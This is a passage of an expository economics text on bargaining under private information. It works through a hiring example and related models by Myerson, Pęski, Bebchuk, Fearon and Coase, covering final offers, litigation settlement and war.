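With the coin toss, a low type gets a job for certain, at an average wage of 60, and a high type gets a job half the time, at a wage of 100. Both dictated outcomes reach the limit of 60 in the formula above, since 40 + 20 + 0 = 60 and 0 + 0 + 60 = 60. Their average does too, so the coin toss is incentive efficient. Under Myerson's random-dictatorship axiom, a coin toss between the two sides' demands should be a solution if it is efficient and it is clear what each side would demand as dictator, as is the case here.

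Each type of worker gets the same average payoff as when the firm knows the outside option, 60 or 80. Only the firm is worse off when the outside option is private, as its average gain falls from 35 to 30.

### Why a dictator should not reveal its type

It is not always clear what an informed dictator would demand. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* gives the example of a seller who alone knows the quality of an object. A high-quality object is worth 5 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, and a low-quality one is worth 0 to the seller and 5 to the buyer. The buyer believes the quality is high with probability 2/5, and so expects the object to be worth 7 to them.

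A seller who could dictate the terms might demand a price of 7 whatever the quality, which gives the low-quality seller a gain of 7 and the high-quality seller a gain of 2. Alternatively, the seller could report the quality and charge the buyer's full value, 10 for high quality or 5 for low, with only a 1/2 chance of a sale after a report of high quality. A low-quality seller who lied would get 10 half the time, which is no better on average than getting 5 for certain. Under this plan the low-quality seller gains 5 and the high-quality seller gains 2.5 on average.

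The low-quality seller prefers the flat price of 7, and the high-quality seller prefers the other plan. But they can't each demand their favourite, because only low-quality sellers would then demand 7, and the buyer would refuse to pay 7 for an object worth 5. A dictator therefore has to choose the same terms whichever type it is, compromising between what it wants and what it would have wanted as the other type.

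Salamanca argues that in this case both types of seller should charge the buyer's full value. The buyer then breaks even whatever the quality, so guessing the seller's type gives the buyer no reason to refuse the plan. No other incentive-compatible plan is better for both types of seller. Myerson calls a plan with these two properties a strong solution.

The worker's demand for 100 is also a strong solution, though a high type would prefer some other rules. Suppose the firm hired workers who report an outside option of 20 at a wage of 90, and half of those who report 60 at a wage of 160. Both types would report honestly, the firm would break even on average, and the high type would gain 50 instead of 40. But the low type would gain 70 instead of 80, so only a high type would have a reason to ask for this rule. A firm that realized this would refuse, since it loses 60 on every high type it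 hires at 160, but it can accept a wage of 100 whatever it believes about the worker's type.

### Myerson's other two axioms

Some bargaining problems have no strong solution, and in others the coin toss is wasteful. Salamanca illustrates the waste with a seller who has no private information. The object is worth nothing to the seller and 10 to the buyer, but the seller pays a 60% tax on any income above 5. As dictator, the seller charges 10 and keeps 7, while the buyer as dictator pays nothing. The coin toss gives the seller 3.5 on average and the buyer 5, but a price of 5 would give them 5 each.

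Without the tax, the coin toss would give each side 5. A price of 5 gives each side the same amount with the tax, so by Nash's independence axiom that price should be the solution in both cases. Myerson's extension axiom applies the same idea to private information. If a rule solves a larger problem and is still available in a smaller one, it should solve the smaller one too. This axiom is harder to use than Nash's, because new options can change what people gain by lying. Myerson found a way to add options that makes a coin toss efficient without making the original rule inefficient.

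The remaining axiom, probability invariance, accounts for the difference between his solution and the generalised Nash product. A bargainer's choices depend only on each probability multiplied by the corresponding utility. Suppose the firm gives the low type a probability of 2/3 instead of 3/4, but cares 9/8 as much about money when it faces a low type and 3/4 as much when it faces a high type. The products are still 3/4 and 1/4, so the firm ranks every possible rule as before, and probability invariance requires the solution to stay the same.

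The generalised product fails this test. Its exponents change to 2/3 and 1/3, and the low type's gain falls from 45 to 40 while the high type's rises from 15 to 20. Whether this counts against the product depends on whether a prior has a meaning of its own. If 3/4 is the share of low types in a population, a fair rule should arguably give their interests three quarters of the weight. If it is only the firm's private guess, it is harder to see why it should determine the two types' relative gains.

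### Virtual utility

Myerson also described the neutral solution as a rule that is both efficient and equitable when we measure gains in virtual utility, which adjusts a type's real utility for the temptation that its treatment creates for other types. In the hiring example, low types are tempted to imitate high types, so high types have to set themselves apart by bargaining as if their outside option were better than it is.

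The size of the exaggeration follows from the formula for efficient rules. At a wage of x, the high type's real gain is x − 60, which has a weight of 1/2. We subtract the low type's gain from imitating it, x − 20, with the honesty condition's weight of 1/4 from the derivation. Dividing by the high type's probability, 1/4, gives 2(x − 60) − (x − 20), or x − 100. The high type therefore bargains as if its outside option were 100. Nobody wants to imitate the low type, so its virtual outside option is still 20.

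Splitting the virtual gains equally gives the low type a wage of 60, halfway between 20 and 100. The high type's wage is 100, because hiring a high type creates no virtual gain to split. For the same reason, virtual efficiency doesn't determine how often the firm should hire a high type. One half is the highest probability at which low types don't gain by claiming to be high types.

Kim (2018), in *Neutral Bargaining in Financial Over-The-Counter Markets*, computes a richer example in which the seller's private information includes how much they would lose if the deal failed. A good asset is worth 50 to the buyer and 40 to the seller, and a bad one is worth 30 and 20. Keeping the asset is worth 10 less to a seller who is short of cash. Only the seller knows the asset's quality and whether they are short of cash.

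In the neutral solution, an owner with a bad asset and an urgent need for cash always sells at 20, halfway between the two sides' values. All other owners receive the buyer's full value, 30 for a bad asset and 50 for a good one, but they sell with probability 1/2 if the asset is bad and 1/6 if it is good. This rule, too, is an even mixture of the rules the two sides would dictate.

Another efficient rule in Kim's example sets every price halfway between the two sides' real values. It corresponds to the hiring rule that pays 60 or 80 and hires two thirds of those who claim 60. Kim objects that such a rule is equitable only in real utility, because most owners sell for less than their virtual values. For markets with private information, Kim recommends the neutral price.

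The four rules for the hiring example compare as follows:

| Rule | Low type's wage | High type's wage and chance of a job | Low type's gain | High type's gain | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 65 | 65, always | 45 | 5 | 35 |
| Full-information Nash wages | 60 | 80, 2/3 | 40 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Generalised Nash solution | 65 | 80, 3/4 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Neutral solution | 60 | 100, 1/2 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

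The generalised Nash solution and the neutral solution both give the firm 30, half of what it could get by dictating the terms. The two types' gains also sum to 60 under both solutions. The generalised Nash solution divides this total 3 to 1, the ratio of the types' prior probabilities, and the neutral solution divides it 2 to 1, the ratio of the 80 and 40 they would gain by dictating the terms. The neutral solution is more wasteful, with talks failing in one case out of eight.

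The parties receive actual, not virtual, utility, and a high type who loses the job has an actual outside option of 60. A reader might therefore doubt that virtual gains are the right measure of fairness, and anyone who does needs another reason to adopt the neutral solution. One possible reason is that people bargaining in their own interest would arrive at it.

### Insisting or conceding

Nash began the practice of supporting an axiomatic solution with a bargaining game that leads to it. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen designed such a game for bargaining with private information. Each side first proposes a contract without seeing the other's proposal. Each then privately decides whether to insist on its own proposal or be willing to accept the other's. If both are willing to accept, a coin toss selects one of the two contracts. If only one insists, its contract probably goes through, but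 the talks may collapse. If both insist, the talks collapse.

Suppose two people with no private information are dividing 100. If only one insists on their demand, the talks collapse 5% of the time and both get nothing. In equilibrium, each demands 52.6 and leaves the other 47.4. Conceding and insisting then both give an average of 50, since 95% of 52.6 is 50. If one demanded any more, the other would insist. As the risk of collapse shrinks, both demands approach 50, the Nash solution.

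With private information, each side proposes a contract that specifies terms for every combination of types. De Clippel and colleagues proved that equilibria in which both sides concede approach Myerson's solution as the risk vanishes, provided the limit is efficient given what each side knows and the problem meets mild technical conditions. Under the same conditions, they ruled out Harsanyi and Selten's solution.

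In one example, a laptop maker and a chip supplier share a profit that depends on whether each has new components. The supplier gets only a third of the profit because it is risk-averse. When the supplier has a new chip, the average profit is $13.5 million, and Myerson's solution pays the supplier $4.5 million. When it has an old chip, the average profit is $10.5 million, and Myerson's solution pays it $3.5 million. Harsanyi and Selten's solution pays the supplier $4 million in both cases.

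The main limitation of this result is that de Clippel and colleagues assume that the private information becomes verifiable by the time the parties carry out the contract, so nobody can gain by lying. If the firm could check the worker's outside option before paying the wage, Myerson's solution would give the two types 60 and 80, as the Nash solution does, and the generalised product would give them 55 and 95. The game therefore supports Myerson's way of weighing one type against another, but it does not address the breakdowns in bargaining that deter workers from lying.

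### Offering a menu

Marcin Pęski studies bargaining games without assuming that anyone can verify private information. The games' distinctive feature is that a party can offer a whole mechanism, such as a menu from which the other side chooses, instead of a single price. Pęski watched three Ontario universities negotiate a pension reform with their employees. The universities cared only about the total cost, but didn't know how much the employees valued early retirement compared with benefits for spouses. They ended up offering a menu.

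In *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski 2022), two people bargain over a single good and can also pay each other. One of them, Alice, privately knows what the good is worth to her, and everyone knows what it is worth to Bob. In each round, one of them is chosen at random to propose a mechanism. If the other accepts, they carry it out. If not, they go on to the next round, and the delay makes any eventual gain worth a little less.

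Pęski proved that Bob's equilibrium payoff is unique, and that Alice's nearly always is. The equilibrium outcome is the best one for Bob among those that give every type of Alice at least what she would get if Bob knew her type. When the two are equally likely to propose, and Bob's beliefs meet a standard condition from mechanism design, this outcome is also the neutral solution.

In this model, the private information concerns the value of the good rather than an outside option, and both players get nothing until they agree. We can restate the hiring example to fit it by treating the worker as buying the job from the firm, with any reduction in the wage below 100 as the price. At a wage of 100, the job is worth 80 more than the outside option to the low type and 40 more to the high type. A vacancy is worth nothing to the firm, and Pęski notes that the results extend to the case where Bob,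 here the firm, places no value on the good. A small risk that the talks collapse after each refusal reduces expected gains in the same way as delay does in the model.

The equilibrium is then a menu offering either a job for certain at a wage of 60 or a 1/2 chance of a job at 100. The low type takes the certain job and the high type takes the chance, as in the neutral solution. The firm can't do better, because the formula for efficient rules limits its gain to 60 − 20 − 10 = 30 when the low type must gain at least 40 and the high type at least 20. The generalised Nash solution gives the high type only 15, so it can't be an equilibrium of this game.

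The worker's ability to make complicated offers matters too. If the worker proposes this menu and the firm infers from this that the worker is a high type, the firm will refuse, because it expects to earn nothing from the menu and 20 from further bargaining. The worker can avoid this by letting the firm choose between that menu and a second one, which offers either a certain job at 80 or a 1/2 chance of a job at 100. A firm that is sure it faces a high type can choose the second menu and earn 20. Whatever the firm infers from the offer, it has an acceptable choice, and neither type of worker does worse than before.

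The restatement works only if the outside option is the disagreement payoff. If refusing an offer only causes delay, and the worker gets the outside option only by choosing to leave, the worker gets 50 or 60 rather than 60 or 80 when the firm knows the option. Pęski's theorem doesn't cover that case. It also doesn't cover a job that might be worth less than the outside option, because the good in the model can't have a negative value.

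Pęski's other models don't fill these gaps. *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Mechanisms* (Pęski, 2019) studies players who divide a pie with several parts, such as chocolate and strawberry, and can't pay each other. Only one player's tastes are private. With two parts, the uninformed player again gets the best outcome that leaves every type of the other player with at least its full-information payoff. With three or more parts, this result can fail, and some types may get less than that payoff. Pęski also found that the outcome differs from the neutral solution in a model without payments. The two agree in the 2022 model, but Pęski is unsure whether this is more than a coincidence.

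A second paper, Pęski (2024), *Bargaining with Mechanisms and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, allows both players to have private values for the good, with two types each. Each player is guaranteed at least the probability of being the proposer times what the player would earn by owning the good and naming a price. These minimum payoffs sometimes don't use up all the gains. The remainder, which Pęski puts at no more than 6.25% of the highest possible value, goes to the player whose lowest possible value is smaller. The neutral solution gives it to the other player, so the two solutions agree only when the outcome is ex post efficient.

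This extension doesn't apply to a worker and a firm who both have private alternatives. In Pęski's model, two players compete for a good that only one can have, whereas a worker and a firm who make a deal both give up their alternatives.

### Correlated types and identical types

*The generalized Nash bargaining solution and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Weidner, 1992) examines whether axioms like Harsanyi and Selten's single out the generalised product when the parties can use any incentive-compatible mechanism. They do if the two sides' types are independent, but Harsanyi and Selten's axioms can't be used if the types are correlated. This limitation doesn't affect the hiring example, where the firm has only one type, but it matters when both sides have private alternatives that depend on the same labour market.

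Myerson's theory is less vulnerable to this objection, because its probability invariance axiom allows us to replace correlated types with independent ones. If a worker with good offers thinks that the firm probably has few applicants, we can lower that probability and raise the worker's utility scale for that case by the same factor. The worker's choices don't change, so the solution doesn't either. This argument requires accepting the axiom, which treats beliefs and the importance of money as interchangeable.

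Van Damme and Lang question the axiom that dividing a type into identical parts makes no difference. In their example with a curved frontier, an efficient rule could favour strong types because two strong players would play a guessing game. The game needs two kinds of strong type on each side, but they can have the same preferences and beliefs and differ only in name. If we merge them, each side has only two types, and no efficient rule can favour the strong one. Dividing the strong type therefore makes such a rule possible, so the axiom is a stronger assumption than the example of birthdays suggests.

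### Reopening a failed deal

The most serious objection to both solutions is still van Damme and Lang's, that the parties will reopen talks after a breakdown and that low types, expecting this, will lie. Under the neutral solution, if a worker who lost the draw for the job at 100 could then settle for 80, a low type who claimed an outside option of 60 would average 90, instead of the 60 it gets by being honest.

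One reply is that the parties may be able to commit. Pęski notes that the theory fits cases where the surplus can't be divided a second time, where renegotiation is costly, or where a court or arbitrator enforces the agreement.

Pęski also examined what happens if the players can agree to cancel the chosen terms and start bargaining again. The uninformed side's payoff still can't fall below the level it gets without renegotiation. Suppose the firm offers a slightly more generous menu than the equilibrium one, and some workers want to reopen the talks. Given the delay, at least one type among them could expect no more from new talks than the menu already gives, so that type would keep its choice. The same argument then applies to the remaining workers, until nobody wants to reopen the talks.

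This answers only part of the objection. In Pęski's model, the players can cancel terms that consist of a probability and a payment, so they reconsider a 1/2 chance of a job before the draw. Van Damme and Lang are concerned with what the players do after the worker has lost the draw, when the firm has learned the worker's type and both are worse off without a new deal. Pęski acknowledges that other ways of modelling renegotiation might reduce the uninformed side's payoff, and could not establish how high that payoff might go even in this version.

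A rule that maximises the sum of everyone's expected gains would avoid breakdowns, but in the hiring example it ranks every flat wage from 60 to 100 equally. Van Damme and Lang reject the rule because it doesn't deal adequately with fairness between the types. If the parties can always resume bargaining, how they divide the gains depends on what each can credibly refuse, and for how long.

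## A single final offer

Van Damme and Lang's objection does not apply if the parties get only one chance to agree, as many models assume. One side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other side refuses, the talks end for good, so the outside option is again the disagreement payoff.

### When the firm makes the offer

In the hiring example, the firm's best final offer is 20, the wage it would dictate after winning Myerson's coin toss. Only the low type accepts, so the firm earns 80 from that type and 60 on average, compared with 40 from an offer of 60. Losing the high type wastes an average of 10 out of the possible 70. The firm has no reason to offer any other wage, because a wage between 20 and 60 attracts the same workers as 20, and one above 60 attracts the same workers as 60.

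The firm's best offer depends on the prior probability π that an applicant is a low type. An offer of 20 earns an expected 80π and an offer of 60 earns 40, so the firm offers 60 when π is below 1/2. A low type's pay therefore depends on how common low types are. It is 20 if they make up 51% of applicants and 60 if they make up 49%.

With a continuous range of outside options, let F(w) be the probability that the worker's option is at most w, and let f(w) be the density, the rate at which F rises with w. A wage of w attracts everyone with an option up to w, so the firm expects to earn (100 − w)F(w). Raising the wage by a dollar costs the firm a dollar on every worker it would have hired anyway, or F(w) on average. It also brings in a few more workers, f(w) of them, and the firm earns 100 − w on each. At the best wage, the cost and the benefit are equal:

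100 − w = F(w)/f(w)

Suppose outside options are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Then F(w) is w/100 and f(w) is 1/100, so the right-hand side is w and the best wage is 50. Half the workers leave. Averaged over all workers, the possible gains are 50, of which the firm gets 25, the workers who accept get 12.5, and 12.5 is lost when workers leave.

Bargaining can succeed with every worker. If outside options are spread evenly from 20 to 60, the right-hand side is w − 20, and the firm offers 60 and hires everyone. If they are spread evenly from 20 to 80, the firm still offers 60, and a third of workers leave.

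### Why haggling does not help

The firm might hope to do better by starting low and raising its offer if the worker refuses. Suppose that after a refusal it offers 60 with probability r and otherwise ends the talks. The high type waits for the 60. A low type who waits expects to gain 40r, so the first offer must be at least 20 + 40r. The firm's average profit is then

3/4(80 − 40r) + 1/4 · 40r = 60 − 20r

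The second offer costs the firm more in higher first wages than it earns by hiring the extra high types. For any prior, the profit is 80π + 40r(1 − 2π), so the best r is 0 when low types are the majority and 1 otherwise. The firm makes a final offer of 20 when r is 0 and pays everyone 60 when r is 1.

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, proved a general version of this result for a seller who meets buyers one at a time. If the seller can commit to any procedure and everyone cares only about their average monetary gain, no procedure earns the seller more on average than quoting each buyer a single price.

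In the firm's terms, the proof runs as follows. Any procedure gives each type of worker some chance of a job, and that chance can't be higher for workers with better outside options, or workers would misrepresent themselves. Once we allow for what honesty costs, the firm's average profit is the average, over all types, of the chance of a job times

100 − w − F(w)/f(w)

If outside options are spread evenly from 0 to 100, this expression is 100 − 2w. The firm should then hire everyone whose outside option is below 50 for certain and nobody above, which it can do by offering a wage of 50. For less regular distributions, the expression can change sign several times, so the firm might like to hire some types, skip the next few and hire those after them. It can't, because the chance of being hired can't rise as the outside option rises. Riley and Zeckhauser showed that a single cut-off is still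 the best choice.

The same rule works for a firm that can turn to other applicants, but the wage changes. If outside options are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each new interview costs 1, Riley and Zeckhauser's formula implies a wage of 10 instead of 50. On average, the firm interviews ten people to hire one and earns 80 after paying for the interviews.

There are exceptions. A seller facing very risk-averse buyers can ask for bids and promise to accept higher ones with greater probability. Such buyers bid nearly their full value rather than risk losing the object. With only a few buyers, a seller can also gain by going back to a buyer who refused earlier. In an example with two buyers, this raises expected revenue from 0.69 to 0.73, because the first buyer knows the second may take the object in the meantime.

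### What commitment requires

The firm has to walk away from a worker who refuses 20, although it could still earn 40 by offering 60. Otherwise van Damme and Lang's objection applies, and low types refuse 20 as well. Without commitment, the firm's payoff depends on the rules for further offers.

Worthwhile trades can also be lost when both sides make offers. Ausubel and colleagues point out that in the simple trading game where a seller and a buyer each name a price, the rules forbid trade in 7 cases out of 32 even though the two prices reveal that both would gain.

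Riley and Zeckhauser thought that large stores with established reputations were best able to refuse to haggle. They expected haggling at an antique shop on a back road, because its owner cannot credibly tell a passing motorist that a discount would ruin the shop's reputation. They presented this as a conjecture and supported it only with anecdotes. They also noted that a seller would ideally claim to have fixed prices but quietly cut them to save a sale, and that even big-city hotels did this.

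### When the worker makes the offer

If the worker makes the final offer, both types demand 100, as they would after winning the coin toss. The firm has no reason to refuse, and at 99.99 it would strictly prefer to accept. The worker's outside option affects neither the value of the job nor the firm's own fallback, so the firm can accept without knowing it, and no gains from trade are lost.

The choice of proposer therefore determines most of what a theory of bargaining should explain. Whoever proposes takes all the gains from any deal, and talks fail only when the firm proposes. Choosing the proposer at random, as in Myerson's procedure, shares the gains but only halves the breakdowns. Anyone who uses a final-offer model to explain breakdowns needs a reason to think that the uninformed side sets the terms.

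### Settling before trial

Lawsuits are one of the best-known applications. A trial costs both sides money, so a settlement near the expected judgment would leave both better off. Bebchuk's *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (1984) explains why the two sides might still fail to settle. In the model, the defendant knows how likely the court is to find them liable, and the plaintiff doesn't. The plaintiff makes a final demand, and the case goes to trial if the defendant refuses.

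For example, suppose a defendant who loses at trial must pay 100, a trial costs each side 12, and the defendant's chance of losing is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 80%. A defendant with a 70% chance of losing expects a trial to cost 82 and accepts any demand up to that amount. If the plaintiff demands more, it collects more from each defendant who settles, but more defendants go to trial.

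The plaintiff's demand sets a cut-off, the lowest chance of losing at which a defendant settles. If the plaintiff raises the cut-off by one percentage point, it gains 1 from every defendant who still settles but loses 24, the two sides' combined trial costs, on each defendant who now goes to trial. The best cut-off is 56%, where 24 times as many defendants settle as would switch to trial if the cut-off rose another percentage point. The plaintiff therefore demands 68, and 40% of defendants accept. This is the same rule as the firm's, since F/f again equals the joint gain from a deal with the last type to accept.

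The defendants with the strongest cases go to trial. In this example, plaintiffs win only 38% of trials, although they would win 50% if every case went to court, so trial results are a misleading guide to the merits of all disputes.

Bebchuk used the model to study how the stakes, trial costs and legal rules affect settlement. In the example, 40% of defendants settle. That share would be 20% if the judgment doubled to 200, because the plaintiff would have more to gain from holding out, and 60% if a trial cost each side 18 instead of 12. It would be 32% if the loser had to pay both sides' costs, because this rule adds those costs to the amount at stake.

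### War as the outside option

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, applied the same reasoning to states. Wars are costly, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In his example, two states are dividing 100 dollars. Either can start a war, which costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the full 100. War is worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30. Fearon argued that a rational explanation of war has to account for states' failure to find such a split, and that many popular explanations don't.

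James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" gives private information as one reason states fight. In its model, state A takes as much as it likes of what is in dispute, and state B either accepts this or fights. Suppose the disputed good is worth 100, and both states know that each is equally likely to win a war and that war would cost A 20. A knows only that B's costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40. A could safely take 50, since even a B with no costs would get only 50 on average from fighting. But A does best by taking 60. B then fights if its costs are below 10, which happens a quarter of the time, and A gets 52.5 on average.

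If war cost A 40 or more, it would take only 50 and avoid any risk. Fearon proved that, for a broad range of beliefs about B's costs, A's best choice always carries some risk of war if A's costs are low enough. War can therefore happen even when the two states agree completely about who is stronger.

B could tell A how willing it is to fight, but A would have no reason to believe it. If some announcement led A to demand less, every type of B would make it. Fearon showed that announcements alone change neither A's demand nor the overall risk of war, at least when A doesn't choose its demands at random. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing because a state unwilling to fight would hesitate to do it, but mobilisation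 can itself raise the risk of war.

This result about announcements that don't directly affect payoffs depends partly on the final offer, which gives B only the share of the gain from peace that A has to concede. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, found that when both sides share the benefits of avoiding war, a larger demand can convince the other side that a state is more willing to fight, even if making the demand has no direct effect on payoffs.

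The final offer is otherwise less restrictive than it looks. In *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, Fey and Kenkel (2019) considered a wide range of procedures in which one state's private information affects the payoffs from war. All the types that settle must get the same terms, so the weaker types accept one settlement and the stronger ones fight, as they would after a final offer. This holds when the procedure has no chance element and neither side randomises. Fey and Kenkel also proved that, even when chance is allowed, the uninformed state can't do better than make a final offer. They found that the offer can remain credible without commitment if the informed state is free to fight at any time.

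On this theory, states that choose their procedures well should face the same risk of war whether or not they issue an ultimatum. Some earlier writers on diplomacy had expected ultimatums to make war more likely. Fey and Kenkel examined 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007, counting as an ultimatum any specific demand with a deadline and a threat of force. They found that ultimatums had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood of war, and the estimated effect was negative. This supports the theory only weakly, because states may issue ultimatums mainly when they expect the other side to give in.

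### When the private fact affects both sides

B's cost of fighting affects only B's payoff from war, but B's military strength also affects A's payoff, because A is more likely to lose to a strong opponent. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders had better information about both armies than Russia's leaders did. Russia underestimated Japan and refused to compromise, and Fearon argued that Japan could not have corrected the mistake just by announcing how good its army was. Lawsuits have the same feature, since the plaintiff can expect little at trial from a defendant who is likely to win.

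Fey and Ramsay (2011) showed in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that whether any procedure can guarantee peace can depend on which information is private. If only the costs of war are private, some procedure always avoids war, for example one in which an arbitrator gives each state a share equal to its known chance of winning. If strength is private and the costs of war are low, no procedure can guarantee peace as long as either state is free to fight.

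The lawsuit shows why. Everyone knows that a settlement would save 24, whatever the defendant's chance of losing. If every case settled, every defendant would have to pay the same on average, for the same reason that every worker would have to get the same wage. A defendant with a 20% chance of losing would pay at most 32, so the plaintiff would get at most 32 on average. But the plaintiff can get 38 on average by taking every case to trial, and so won't agree to settle them all. This problem doesn't arise in the hiring example, because a flat wage of 60 leaves the firm with 40, more than its fallback of zero.

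An outsider could close the gap by contributing 6 per case. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a powerful third country might subsidise peace in this way. Without a subsidy, no procedure could settle every case unless combined trial costs were at least 30, and the plaintiff's best final demand would settle every case only if they were at least 60. Between those levels, trials happen only because the plaintiff is trying to get more than a safe demand would bring.

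Letting the informed side make the offer no longer solves the problem either. Suppose the defendant makes the final offer and has either a 20% or an 80% chance of losing, with equal probability. A trial would be worth 8 to the plaintiff in the first case and 68 in the second. If the plaintiff always accepted 8, every defendant would offer 8. In one equilibrium, each defendant offers what a trial would be worth to the plaintiff, but the plaintiff has to refuse five out of seven offers of 8 to keep defendants with weak cases from making them. A defendant with an 80% chance of losing expects to pay 92 if refused, so offering 68 is just as good as risking an offer of 8. About 36% of all cases go to trial, compared with 50% if the plaintiff makes the final demand.

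In hiring, the worker's private information may also affect what a deal is worth to the firm, because good workers often get good outside offers. Suppose outside options are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each worker is worth one and a half times their outside option to the firm. A wage of 40 attracts workers whose options average 20, so the firm pays 40 for workers worth 30 on average. It would lose money at any other wage too, so it hires nobody, although every worker would be worth more there than elsewhere. Ausubel and colleagues show that no other procedure can do better in this case, and that trade can be efficient only if workers are worth at least twice their outside options to the firm.

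## Repeated offers and the option to leave

A final offer of 20 is the firm's best choice only if the offer is final. If nothing prevents a second offer, the firm will want to make one after a refusal. The outcome then depends on whether the worker's 20 or 60 is the cost to the worker of doing the job or the pay from another job that the worker can leave for. With a single offer the difference doesn't matter, because either way the worker accepts any wage above that number. With repeated offers, the wage can be about 60 in the first case and 20 in the second.

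### Waiting for a better offer

Suppose 20 and 60 are the worker's costs of doing the job, such as effort and travel. The worker has no other job to go to and gets nothing without this one. The firm makes one offer per period, and a gain that comes a period later is worth only δ times as much.

After a refusal, the firm thinks it probably faces a high type and raises its offer to 60. A low type who waits for that offer gains 40 one period later, worth 40δ today, so the low type rejects any first offer below 20 + 40δ. With δ at 0.95, the firm first offers 58, which the low type accepts, and then 60, which the high type accepts. The firm's average profit is 60 − 20δ, or 41. This profit formula is the same as the earlier one for a firm that makes a second offer with probability r, with δ in place of r. As the periods get shorter, δ approaches 1, the first offer approaches 60 and the profit falls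 toward 40.

The economist Ronald Coase described the same problem in 1972 for a monopolist who sells a durable good. Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) explains that a monopolist who has sold to the most eager customers is tempted to cut the price for the rest. Customers foresee this and wait, so the monopolist has to charge little more than the cost of production from the start. Coase thought this would happen "in the twinkling of an eye", and economists call the prediction the Coase conjecture.

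### Why the first offer is already close to 60

Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985), in *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information*, and Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1986) proved versions of the conjecture for bargaining. Their argument starts with the order in which workers accept offers. A low type gains more from the job than a high type, so it loses more by waiting. A low type therefore accepts any offer that a high type accepts, which theorists call the skimming property. Each refusal then makes the firm more confident that it faces a high type.

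The firm also never offers more than 60. If its highest offer were 70, a high type would gain 10 by accepting it. With δ at 0.95, that type would accept 69.5 rather than wait a period for 70, and so would a low type. The firm would then have no reason to offer 70. The same reasoning rules out every maximum above 60.

Finally, the talks have a last offer, because once high types make up more than half of the workers who might still be there, the firm does best to offer 60 and end the talks. We can then work backwards. The offer before 60 must be 20 + 40δ, the one before that 20 + 40δ², and so on, until we reach the firm's prior. In the hiring example, two offers are enough. If 99 applicants in 100 were low types, the firm would have more reason to start low, but even with very short periods it would make only seven offers, starting at 20 + 40δ⁶. If a day's delay reduces payoffs by 5% and the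 firm can make an offer every minute, the talks last at most six minutes and the first offer is 59.99.

The skimming property requires every type to want the same thing, here a higher wage. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies proposals to a veto player whose possible types want different things. Suppose a legislature wants a budget of 100, the budget is 0 without agreement, and the president's ideal is either 40 or 70. The legislature can first propose slightly under 40. A president whose ideal is 40 signs, but one whose ideal is 70 would rather wait for 100. The legislature can then insist on 100, because only a president with the higher ideal would have rejected the first proposal. If such presidents are common enough, the legislature does nearly as well as if it could commit to its proposals.

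### When there is no smallest gain

The firm can reach a last offer because it gains at least 40 from hiring any worker. Theorists call this the gap case, in which everyone knows that the gain from a deal exceeds some positive minimum. Ausubel and colleagues state the general result that the equilibrium is normally unique when there is a gap and the types who gain least meet a technical condition.

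If costs run from 0 to 100, there is no gap. After every refusal, the firm could hire some of the remaining workers at a slightly higher wage, so no offer has to be the last. The Coase conjecture still holds in stationary equilibria, in which a worker's decision depends only on the current offer. In these equilibria, the wage is close to 100 when periods are short, and the firm earns almost nothing.

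Ausubel and Deneckere showed in 1989 that many other equilibria exist. McAfee and Wiseman, in *Capacity Choice Counters Coase Conjecture*, describe how the threat of reverting to the Coasian equilibrium sustains them. Suppose workers expect the firm to raise its wage slowly. If it ever raises the wage faster, they expect it to behave as in the Coasian equilibrium from then on, and they hold out for nearly 100. That would hurt the firm, so it keeps to the slow schedule, and workers with low costs accept early because higher wages would take too long to arrive. The same threat fails when there is a gap, because everyone can work backwards from the last offer.

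In principle, a gap of one cent rules out these equilibria, but an outside observer could not tell whether a real negotiation has such a gap. The uniqueness of the Coasian outcome is therefore a weaker reason to expect it than it first appears.

Firms can also avoid the problem in ways that don't depend on patience. Coase pointed out that a monopolist can rent the good instead of selling it. Another way is a best-price promise. Suppose a firm hires from a pool of 100 workers, 75 of them low types, and promises that if it ever pays a higher wage, everyone it has already hired will get it too. Once it has hired the low types at 20, raising the wage to 60 would earn it 1,000 (40 on each of the 25 high types) but cost it 3,000 (40 more for each of the 75 low types). So it leaves the wage at 20, and low types gain nothing by waiting.

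### When the worker can leave

Now suppose 20 and 60 are what other jobs pay. The firm's job is no burden to the worker, and a worker who refuses an offer can either take the other job at once or wait for the firm's next offer. Waiting also delays the other job, so a job paying 60 is worth only 57 to a worker who takes it a period later.

Board and Pycia (2014), in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, proved that in a model of this kind there is only one equilibrium, and that the firm makes its best single offer in every period. The argument starts from the type with the least to gain:

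1. As before, the firm never offers more than the highest outside option among the workers who might still be there, which is 60.
2. A high type who waits therefore gets at most 60 a period later, worth 57 today. It can have 60 today by leaving, so unless the current offer is at least 60, it leaves.
3. Anyone who stays must then be a low type. The firm has no reason to offer that worker more than 20 in the next period, which is worth 19 today, so a low type doesn't wait either.
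4. Since nobody waits, everyone treats the first offer as final and accepts it if it is at least as good as the other job. The firm offers 20.

With more types, the same argument eliminates them one at a time, starting with the type that has the best outside option. The firm earns as much as it would if it could commit. The high type has already taken the other job, so the parties can't reopen the talks in the way van Damme and Lang expect.

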